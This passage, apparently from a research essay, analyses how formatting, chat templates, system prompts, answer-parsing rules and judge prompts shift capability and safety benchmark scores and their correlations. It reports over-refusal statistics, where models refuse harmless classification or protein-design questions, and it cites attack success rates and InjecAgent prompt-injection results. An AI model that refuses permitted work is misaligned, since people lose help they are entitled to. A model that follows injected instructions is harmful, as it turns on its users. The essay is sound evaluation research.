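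In other tests, the chat template raised scores. Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) tested seven open models on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing 450 to 500 words. All seven improved, and Zephyr-7b-beta gained 39 points but still came last. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that the template raised the validity of Llama-3.2-3B's judgements of job applicants from 0.32 to 0.55, though the same model lost 18 points in Westerhoff and colleagues' maths test.

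In *CaLLM* (2026), Gemma 3 scored 0.21 on one set of tasks with its own template and 0.31 with a plain layout borrowed from Alpaca, an older model. On a second set, the averages were almost equal because the native template helped on classification and hurt on longer answers. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) compared raw text with the native format on 320 test events and also found that its five models did not all move in the same direction. How many points a chat template adds or removes depends on the model, the task and the answer format.

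The effect of chat templates on scores caused a small dispute on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*, Etherll complained that the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-della-test had fallen a lot once the leaderboard applied the model's chat template, and asked the staff to undo the change. The staff replied that a model that comes with a template should run with it. They added that the system kept only each model's most recent evaluation, with or without a template, and that they planned to distinguish the two kinds of run. Neither side gave figures. When a ranking mixes the two kinds of run, formats differ between models, so even a template's main effect can contribute to a correlation.

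### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Many of the large effects above come from scoring programs that failed to parse answers or scored them too strictly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this is true of prompt sensitivity in general. They find it odd that models trained on a wide variety of prompts would do worse when a prompt is reworded, and suggest that the models usually give the same answer in different words.

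To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by rephrasing the original prompts, and the team used all of them without selecting those with large effects. They scored the models in two ways. The conventional method compared the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice tests, and used rules to extract the answer and match it to the correct one in open-ended tests. The alternative used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to decide whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

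The difference was dramatic on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the rankings of the same four open models under different templates:

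| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

A lenient judge could produce this stability, so Hua and colleagues had people grade 600 answers from one model on each benchmark (50 questions in all 12 templates). They largely agreed with the judge. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed little. On the maths benchmark MATH, rules that recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's (0.96 for both), so the grader doesn't have to be a language model.

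Sclar and colleagues found that when a format led to low accuracy, the model had often failed to give a valid answer. For the Falcon models, accuracy and the share of valid answers correlated at 0.93 or more. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which covers four models and five output formats, likewise traces much of the difference in accuracy to parse failures.

One gap in this argument is that, for multiple choice, the two scoring methods differ in more than strictness, since one uses the probabilities of the options and the other uses a written reply. Another is that *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The study tested eight open models on 52 tasks, varying the format in much the same way as Sclar and colleagues. Gemma's standard deviation across formats was about 1.5 points when comparing option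 probabilities and 16 points when matching the written reply exactly. Comparing probabilities was the more stable method for all eight models. Every prompt included two solved examples, which may have made the expected labels clearer. A method's stability seems to depend on how well it fits the replies that a particular prompt produces.

Some sensitivity to the template remains even when the judge does the grading. The correlation of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond means that the ranking of the four open models still depends a good deal on the template. Hua and colleagues report 0.90 for all seven models, but the other three are commercial models that score well above the open ones, at least on ARC-Challenge, which makes a stable ranking easier to get. In the human grading, Gemma 2 was either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on 73% of questions overall, but on only 52% of the difficult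 GPQA-Diamond questions.

These changes in single answers can largely cancel out in an average. Sadrieh (2026) analysed four models in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* and found that 54% of the variability on single questions came from the combination of a template with a particular question. A template was rarely the best or the worst on every question. This matters to a user who asks one question, but much less for a correlation between benchmark scores, which depends on averages over hundreds of questions.

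Hua and colleagues dispute that formatting changes what a model can do. The first premise of the common-cause argument is only that formatting changes the score, whether through a scoring artefact or a real lapse in reasoning. Hua and colleagues' result does narrow the premise, which applies to benchmarks scored with option probabilities or strict matching, and much less to those scored with a good judge or good rules.

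### Newer and larger models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on ten of their tasks. The table gives averages over those tasks:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across formats | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Individual tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points on the two large models. Asking each question in several formats and taking a majority vote reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

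The spread was harder to reduce in the small models. Fine-tuning them on varied formats raised their accuracy but significantly reduced the spread on only one of the eight. Batch Calibration, which subtracts each option's average log-probability over a batch of questions, significantly reduced it on six. This method relies on the correct answers being distributed fairly evenly over the options, and its performance fell more than that of the other methods when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

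Size is probably part of the reason for the difference. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in instruction-tuned models, and when the prompt included solved examples. They measured how changing the template alters the influence of word combinations on the answer inside the model, rather than changes in accuracy. Sclar and colleagues had found that none of these three factors removed the spread in accuracy, but the findings are compatible because a reduced effect may still be large.

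Other tests of recent commercial and reasoning models mostly found effects that were small or too uncertain to interpret. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) gave models calculations about electricity grids in four prompt formats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 5% of the right answer in 37% to 38% of cases, whatever the format. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best format in a run of 50 cases was not its best in a run of 100, so the first result may have been luck. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test couldn't determine whether there was an effect of a few points.

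Epoch AI found much larger differences on agent tasks, where the model works through many steps with tools. Changing the agent's harness moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Formatting can explain only part of this, because the harness changes included changes to the tools.

Spreads as large as those of 2023 still occur in open models. Qwen3-32B scored between 0.5% and 51.4% in Westerhoff and colleagues' maths test, and gemma4-31b's range in Parupudi's comparison was even wider. In large commercial models, changes in punctuation and layout seem to move the average score by a few points at most. None of these measurements covers the flagship models of late 2026, so it is only a reasonable guess that they are at least as stable.

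The difference between these two groups matters a great deal for correlations across models. Suppose the real differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points on each of two unrelated tests, and the tests share all of their model-by-format interaction. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 point, like GPT-4.1's variation across formats, the false correlation is 1/101, or about 0.01. With Qwen 2.5 7B's 5.8 points, it is about 0.25. Both correlations are probably too high, because the variation across formats also includes main effects and sampling error, and because averaging over many tasks in a benchmark cancels some of the interaction.

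## How much formatting moves refusal and other safety scores

Many experiments show that prompts affect safety scores, but most of them change what the prompt asks the model to do, for instance by telling it to decline anything doubtful. Only experiments that change just how the request is presented test the second premise, that formatting affects safety scores.

Some changes are hard to classify as either formatting or instructions. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, tested five open models with no system prompt, with one that stressed safety and helpfulness, and with one that stressed only helpfulness. The safety and helpfulness prompt cut the share of requests that the models carried out by 8 to 16 percentage points. The helpfulness prompt cut it by 2 to 11 points, although it contained no instruction to be cautious. For these models, simply having a system prompt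 seems to have worked a little like a safety instruction.

### System prompts and the threshold for refusing

Changes of instruction still matter here because testers use different system prompts. They can also raise a refusal score without making the model better at recognising danger. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying yes-or-no decisions, to separate a model's tendency to refuse from its ability to recognise danger.

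The method needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses, which is the over-refusal rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

Discriminability, d′, is higher when refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more cleanly. The criterion, c, is the threshold for refusing, so a lower value means that the model refuses more readily. In this invented example, one model runs under three system prompts:

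| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Prompt A | 87% | 16% | 2.12 | −0.07 |
| Prompt B | 87% | 10% | 2.41 | 0.08 |

A tester who sends only unsafe requests would score prompts A and B equally, even though prompt A only makes the model more likely to refuse requests in general, while prompt B makes it better at telling which requests to refuse.

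Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, including Answer, Refuse, Clarify and Safe Help, with three levels of clarity per family and three wordings per level. A vague Refuse prompt only tells the model to put safety first, an explicit one specifies which requests to refuse, and the clearest also explains what to do in doubtful cases. They tested ten open-weight models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under these prompts. Because of the cost, they tested three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

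The prompt family mainly changed the criterion (c). The average criterion was 0.302 with Refuse prompts and 0.553 with Answer prompts, and it was lower with Refuse for all 13 models. Partial eta squared is the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside variation due to the other factors. For prompt family, it was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for discriminability. Clearer prompts lowered the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, with a partial eta squared of 0.188, but had no significant effect on discriminability.

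These effects are modest when converted back to rates. For a model with average discriminability (about 2.37), moving the criterion from the Answer average to the Refuse average would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 81% on unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% on safe ones.

A lower criterion for refusing raises both the refusal score and the over-refusal rate. If a tester reports both as safety scores where higher is better, the refusal score rises and the over-refusal score falls. Capability scores can also fall, because a refused exam question earns no points. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. A cautious system prompt could therefore raise a model's refusal score and lower its exam score. If laboratories use different prompts, this would lower the correlation between safety and capability scores across their results.

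When every model gets the same prompt, the prompt can distort a correlation only through the model-by-prompt interaction. Gupta and Tanwisuth's analysis has no term for this interaction, but their F statistics limit how large it can be. About 91% of the variation in the criterion lies between models, 2% between prompt families and 1% between clarity levels, which leaves 6% for the interaction and noise together. If the interaction took up all of that 6%, and a capability test shared all of it at the same relative size, two unrelated traits would correlate at only about 0.06. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because each data point averages over three wordings and because the three commercial models answered different requests, which may have exaggerated the differences between models.

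The labels are a weaker part of the study. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the replies into six kinds without seeing the requests. One human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies, but agreement was higher on the replies the rater called refusals (18 of 21). Most of the disagreement was over replies that offered a safe alternative, which the signal detection analysis counts as non-refusals. The study also doesn't test role markers, because all the open models ran with their own chat templates.

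### One restrictive sentence

Much larger effects appear in Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, who gave 19 models questions about computational protein design at three levels of biological risk. To check whether their neutral system prompt had shaped the results, they ran five of the models on 36 of the questions under four alternatives. The table shows the percentage of replies that were refusals:

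| Model | No system prompt | Researcher using judgement | User with credentials | "When in doubt, refuse" | Range (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 26.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

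The two Anthropic models look stable and the other three do not, almost entirely because one prompt orders the model to refuse. Without that prompt, the scores for Mistral Large 3 and Nova Pro do not change at all, and DeepSeek R1's range falls to 10.6 pp. Nova Pro went from 0% to 86.7% because it followed an instruction, not because of formatting. Claude Opus 4.7 was already close to 100%, so its score had little room to rise.

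Most of the Anthropic refusals were content-filter notices from the company's interface. Weidener and colleagues take this as evidence of a filter outside the model that reacts to the topic regardless of the system prompt. That explanation doesn't fully fit the results, because Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of the benign questions when the system prompt was used to vouch for the user, up from 41.7%. Each figure is based on only 12 questions.

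The choice of scoring method can easily reverse such a result, as it did for DeepSeek R1. One of the judge models often labelled R1's long replies "non-responsive". When Weidener and colleagues counted those replies as refusals, the restrictive prompt appeared to lower R1's refusal rate from 93.3% to 77.2%, but when they excluded those replies, the prompt raised the rate from 15.0% to 31.1%.

### Telling the model to pick an answer

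The answer format affects how often models refuse harmless requests. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 open models three classification tasks, such as judging how offensive a text is. The prompts asked how a person of a certain background would classify the text. They came in three wordings and three answer formats:

- Unforced prompts let the model explain itself.
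- Semi-forced prompts told it to answer only with the label.
- Forced prompts added that it had to pick one of the options.

Since every request was harmless, every refusal was an over-refusal. Each refusal also left a classification question unanswered, so it would lower a capability score too.

The models tended to refuse more when the prompt left them free to explain. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the time with unforced prompts but 17.3% on average across all three formats, so nearly all its refusals must have come from the unforced one. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, with 39.7% and 13.2%. The two Llama-2 models showed the opposite pattern. Llama-2-7B refused 60.9% of the time with unforced prompts and 76.5% on average, so at least one of the stricter formats must have produced more refusals. *My Answer is C* found the same exception on opinion survey questions,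 where every model it tested except Llama-2-7B-Chat refused most often under the loosest instructions.

This is a model-by-format interaction, as was the effect of the answer format on BBQ in *Safety Under Scaffolding*.

Part of the effect may come from the scoring. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with any of a list of phrases, including "No". Some of their prompts were questions beginning "Would a...", so an ordinary answer such as "No, that person would call it neutral" would count as a refusal. Such answers are more likely when the model may write full sentences. Even with this possible inflation, the prompt affected refusals less overall than the choice of model, the task or the imagined person. The newest Llama and Qwen models in the study hardly refused, so there were few refusals for a format to change.

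### The same request in other words

Rewording a request changes more than its layout but keeps its meaning. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared four other versions of each of 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Five models received the same texts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply was a refusal and, separately, whether it gave useful help with the harmful aim.

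Average scores changed little across the five versions. Mean refusal rates ranged from 75% to 82%, and only 6 of 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a significant change in unsafe replies, mostly a decrease. Replies to individual requests changed much more. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe reply in the original wording got an unsafe one in at least one other version. Of 250 harmless requests, 6% to 18% were newly refused in at least one version. Random variation between runs did not cause these changes. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature 0, no safe reply became unsafe.

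Changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the average for capability scores, but only partly for safety scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most unsafe replies of the five models with the original wording (18.9%) and the second fewest with indirect questions (6.8%). Splitting the variation in Zhou and colleagues' full table of unsafe replies gives a standard deviation of just under 4 points between models, about 1 point between versions and about 3 points for the interaction between model and version. If a capability test had the same proportions and shared that interaction completely, the two scores would correlate at roughly 0.4 even if the traits they measure were unrelated.

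That is far more than the 0.06 from Gupta and Tanwisuth's data, but it is uncertain because it comes from five models with fairly similar scores, and part of the interaction is sampling error. The judge rated the indirect questions as keeping the harmful intent in only 82.4% of cases, so some of DeepSeek-V3's improvement came from milder requests.

The same change to a prompt can make a model look less safe on one score and safer on another. When the English prompts were translated into Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6%, but its share of unsafe replies also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Many of its Chinese replies were evidently neither refusals nor useful to somebody planning harm.

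In a five-day project in 2026, a small team tested 14 models on safety behaviours other than refusal, namely honesty, sycophancy and willingness to persuade people of harmful claims. A language model wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, with changes that included typos, formatting and tone. The results were mostly inconsistent. Larger changes to the prompt did not reliably have larger effects, and more capable models were not reliably steadier. On sycophancy, nearly all the models varied more between versions of a prompt than between repeated runs of the same prompt, but this was less clear for honesty and persuasion.

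One variation, presenting the situation as hypothetical, consistently increased sycophancy, especially in the weaker models. With 26 variations and three tests, one such pattern could have occurred by chance. The team had only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times, and many scores were already close to 0 or 1. The results give some reason to think that wording affects sycophancy scores, but they can't be used to estimate by how much, and they provide very little evidence about layout.

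### Refusal without the role markers

The clearest evidence on pure formatting comes from chat templates. *SORRY-Bench* ran the same five models with their role markers and then without them. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that the models did not carry out:

| Model | With role markers | Without role markers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 88 | 72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86 | 56 |
| Gemma-7B | 82 | 74 |
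| Llama-3-8B | 78 | 78 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65 | 67 |

The requests did not change, so this is a formatting effect in the strict sense. The effect differs greatly between models. Llama-2-7B drops from second place to last, and the Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.2. A laboratory that left out the markers for all five models would get a safety ranking almost unrelated to the one from a correct run. Five models are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, but with 440 requests, a drop of 30 points in one model and none in another is unlikely to be due to chance.

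The benchmark counts any reply that doesn't help with the unsafe request, even nonsense, as a refusal. If the missing markers made a model write nonsense, its refusal score would go up, so the Llama-3 models' behavior may have changed more than the table shows.

Models learn when to refuse from conversations that carry particular markers, and the habit may not carry over fully to other text. This mismatch between training and testing is probably why formatting affects refusal. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect in chat models that users fine-tune for a new task. How much of the original safety behaviour survives depends strongly on the prompt templates used during fine-tuning and afterwards. The best results came from fine-tuning without a safety prompt and then adding one in later use. Because the templates include safety instructions,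 though, these results do not isolate the effect of the markers.

Smaller differences between templates can also matter. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) measured how often one automated attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The rate was 77% with the chat template that Meta recommends and 85% with the default version in Hugging Face's software. They calculated that a success rate of 50% on 150 prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 58%, so on a test of that size the difference between the templates could be chance. Leaving out the system message had a much larger effect, lowering the rate to 47%. In *SORRY-Bench*, by contrast, models without a system prompt refused less, so a change of format that makes a model look safer on one test may not do so on another.

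Some comparisons between models hold when the template changes. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined small models that had become less safe as they learned to imitate larger ones. Without the tokens that mark where a text begins and a turn ends, attacks still succeeded more often on the imitators than on the original small models, by 9.4 points for Llama, 7.7 for Gemma and 6.0 for Qwen. The format affected the size of the gap but not its direction. A format probably affects two versions of one model in similar ways, so this is an easier case than comparing models from different developers.

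The second premise therefore holds for open models run with the wrong role markers, and probably for answer formats that let some models avoid answering. The largest of these effects come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the Llama-3 models in *SORRY-Bench* already showed almost no change. With most commercial models, the company applies the chat template, so a tester can't leave it out. There is little evidence on small surface changes. Misspelling the requests in *SORRY-Bench* changed the share that models carried out by 5 points or less in six of eight models, and by 12 points in Gemma-7B. None of these experiments varied only punctuation and spacing on a large refusal test, as Sclar and colleagues did for capability, so they don't show how much such changes affect refusal scores.

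## How unreadable answers and scoring rules enter both scores

One formatting problem can change both a capability score and a safety score, most concretely by making a reply unreadable to the scoring program. On an exam, such a reply is nearly always marked wrong. On a safety test, it can be counted as a pass, counted as a failure or left out of the average, depending on a rule that few readers of the score see.

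### A worked example

Suppose that a model would get 80% of exam questions right and behave safely on 70% of the items in a safety test if the program could read every reply. Both tests demand a fixed answer format, however, and the model breaks it at random in 20% of its replies. Its exam score falls to 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Its safety score depends on the rule:

| Unreadable answers | Calculation | Safety score |
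|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Count as unsafe | 0.80 × 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Drop out | (0.80 × 0.70) / 0.80 | 0.70 |

If every model broke the format equally often, the correlation between the two scores would stay the same, because each set of scores would keep its order and relative distances. The correlation can change when the unreadable share varies between models. A second model with the same ability and safety that always keeps to the format would score 0.80 and 0.70. If unreadable answers count as safe, the first model has a lower exam score than the second but a higher safety score, which lowers the correlation. If they count as unsafe, the first model scores lower on both tests, which raises the correlation.

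Let u be a model's unreadable share, and assume that it is the same on both tests and unrelated to ability and safety. The covariance of the two scores across models is then:

- −Var(u) × mean true accuracy × (1 − mean true safety), if unreadable answers count as safe
- Var(u) × mean true accuracy × mean true safety, if they count as unsafe

Suppose that ability and safety are unrelated across a set of models, which average 80% accuracy, 70% safety and 20% unreadable answers, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The capability and safety scores then correlate at −0.25 if unreadable answers count as safe and at 0.46 if they count as unsafe. If the unreadable share has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlations are −0.08 and 0.18. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe has the larger effect because most answers in this example are safe, so it changes the safety score more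 than counting them as safe does.

Every model in the example gets the same format, so the false correlation comes from a model-by-format interaction that the two tests share, as the third premise requires.

### How often models break the format

*Format Sensitivity Index* measured how much the unreadable share can vary. The study gave four models 200 questions from each of seven question-answering benchmarks, using five "wrappers" that asked for the answer in different forms:

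- **Plain:** only the final answer.
- **JSON:** a JSON object with the single key "answer" and no Markdown.
- **Structured:** lines of keys and values, including "answer:".
- **Structured with delimiters:** an "answer:" line between a begin marker and an end marker.
- **Deliberate:** some reasoning, then a final line with the answer.

Each model answered every question five times in every wrapper, which made 140,000 replies. Unreadable replies counted as wrong. For each model and benchmark, the Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the model's accuracy in its best wrapper minus its accuracy in its worst. The Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the same difference for the share of readable replies. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks, in percentage points:

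| Model | FSI | PSI |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with JSON. It began 85.3% of its JSON replies with a Markdown code fence, which the wrapper forbade. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never broke a format, and its accuracy hardly changed.

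A regression estimates how much of the change in scores comes from replies that don't follow the required format. It predicts accuracy from the share of replies that are readable, with a separate constant for each model, benchmark and wrapper. Predicted accuracy rises by about 82 points as that share goes from zero to 100%. The worked example would give the same slope if models got 82% of their readable answers right. The readable share also explains 82% of the variation that remains after accounting for the constants. That variation includes the model-by-wrapper interaction, because the wrapper constants capture only average effects.

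However, the test limited replies to 24 tokens, so a model that followed the deliberate wrapper and reasoned first could easily run out of space. All four models are fairly old, and none of the seven benchmarks measures safety.

Unreadable answers can affect both scores only if the same models produce them on both kinds of test. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which proposes replacing pattern matching with a small language model, reports the share of unreadable answers for each model and benchmark. Across 22 of its models, the shares on MMLU and TruthfulQA have a Spearman correlation of about 0.71. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and some researchers use it as a safety benchmark. But 19 of the 22 models had unreadable shares below 7% on MMLU. EuroLLM-1.7B had 94% on MMLU and 66% on TruthfulQA, and the 3B Llama model had 22% and 17%. In a sample like this, a few small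 models could produce most of the false correlation between safety and capability scores.

### The rules that testers use

Capability benchmarks commonly count an unreadable answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, also counts refusals and missing replies as wrong, so that a model cannot raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions.

Safety tests differ more in how they score unreadable answers. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, includes unreadable replies in the total but never counts them as errors, so in effect it scores them as safe. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) also counts an agent's malformed tool calls as safe, because a call that does not run cannot do harm. This is a sensible way to measure damage, but it can score an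 agent as safe when the failed call was an attempt to do harm.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as incorrect, and therefore as unsafe, but excluded 625 empty replies, 519 of which had reached the length limit. A model that reached this limit could lose a point or have the item excluded, depending on whether it had written anything.

Free-text tests of harmful requests have no fixed answer format to break, but many, like *SORRY-Bench*, still count a useless reply as safe, while a capability test would mark it down. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) notes that StrongREJECT, a widely used grading method, instructs its judge to treat irrelevant or non-specific replies as refusals. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which uses sound and images, found that a judge rated replies as safe when the model had misunderstood the request.

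Refusals can also raise a safety score while lowering a capability score. *GlobeBench* (2026), a capability benchmark in which models simulate an environment, recorded 3,696 refusals, all from four Claude models, and counted them as failures.

The best real example of what the rule does to a correlation comes from Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They ran InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools, and published each model's score under all three rules. Their paper also lists accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA for 18 of the models. Combining the two sets of figures gives these Pearson correlations:

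| Unreadable outputs | Correlation with GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B's safety score (%) | o3-mini's safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 0.25 | 73.7 | 87.3 |
| Drop out | 0.41 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| Count as unsafe | 0.54 | 12.3 | 87.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks last of the 18 models under the "unsafe" rule but above five of them under the "safe" rule. With so few models, each correlation is uncertain. The differences between the correlations are more informative, because all three rows use the same models and replies.

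The share of readable answers ranged from 38.7% to 100% and tended to be higher in more capable models, so low capability may have caused the unreadable ones. Unreadability would then be a mediator between capability and the safety score. An unfamiliar format would be a common cause if it had also lowered the same models' GPQA scores, but these figures can't show whether it did. Either way, the choice of scoring rule changes the correlation by almost 0.3.

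### Why dropping answers is not neutral

Dropping unreadable answers gave the right safety score in the worked example only because the model broke the format at random. If all 20 unreadable answers out of 100 were instead refusals of harmful requests, 50 of the 80 readable answers would be safe, and the score would fall from 70% to 62.5%. If all 20 were unsafe, the score would rise to 87.5%.

Unreadable replies often share a cause, such as refusal, or are more common in some models than in others. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies were unreadable because it declined on ethical grounds to give an opinion. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found 154 refusals in two sets of replies from a bias test, all from Llama 3.1. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgements, 7.1% of all replies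 were unreadable, but the share was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share also varied with the experimental condition.

Asking again may not help. *ScopeBench* sent the prompts behind unreadable replies back to three models once, and every new reply was unreadable too.

The treatment of missing and unreadable replies can change a result substantially. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, reports that one failure rate fell by 72.9% between two conditions when the analysis dropped those replies, but by 55.5% when it counted them as incorrect. Most of the missing data came from failed connections to the models rather than from formatting, but the statistical problem is the same.

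Some researchers exclude models that give too many unreadable answers, which can remove capable models as well as weak ones. Wang and colleagues required at least 90% valid output on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. This removed Qwen3-32B and, in a later round, GPT-5, which had given valid verdicts on only 20.1% of the records.

A filter like this can create a correlation between ability and caution even when the two are unrelated. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of able-cautious, able-bold, weak-cautious and weak-bold models. Weak models break the format more often and cautious models refuse more often, so the weak-cautious models give the most unreadable replies. If the filter removes only those models, ability and caution correlate at 0.5 among the rest.

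### Judges and their prompts

An LLM judge can understand an answer that a pattern search would miss, and Hua and colleagues used such judges to remove much of the prompt sensitivity in capability scores. But a judge also needs a prompt, and *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much the wording of that prompt matters. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 harmful requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies with 12 different prompts.

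The 12 prompts came in four groups of three, and all defined harm in the same way. Half told the judge to assess a reply claim by claim, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half gave the judge the role of an expert, and half did not. The three prompts in a group differed only in wording. The table shows the percentage of replies the judge called harmful under two prompts from one group. The first called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and the second a "seasoned content safety specialist", with other small differences. The last column gives the range over all 12 prompts.

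| Model | "Senior evaluator" | "Seasoned specialist" | Range over 12 prompts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 12.1 | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

Rewording alone changed a model's score by 10.8 pp on average, taking the largest swing within any one group of prompts. The average range over all 12 prompts was only slightly larger, at 13.4 pp. Much of the disagreement concerned copyright, where harm is often debatable. The share of copyright requests judged harmful varied by 39.6 pp across prompts, but by at most 5.4 pp in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so could not determine which prompt is the most accurate.

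The model rankings changed much less than the scores. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they reverse, averaged 0.89. Stricter prompts mostly widened the gaps between models, with the largest increases in harmful verdicts for models that already had many.

In Zhang's full results, the standard deviation is about 8.8 points between models, 4.0 between judge prompts and 3.6 for the interaction between model and prompt. If two safety tests measured unrelated traits but used the same judge and prompt, and the interaction affected both identically, their scores would correlate at about 0.15. If each laboratory used its own judge prompt for both tests, the main effect of the prompt would also contribute, and the correlation would be about 0.28.

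A judge used on several safety benchmarks adds a common component to their scores only if it reacts to something that a model does on all of them, such as adding warnings to its replies. If the judge is equally strict with every model, its strictness doesn't contribute to this component. A judge may also apply different standards to different replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that called a Hindi translation of a reply unsafe because it lacked a warning, but accepted the English original, which also lacked one.

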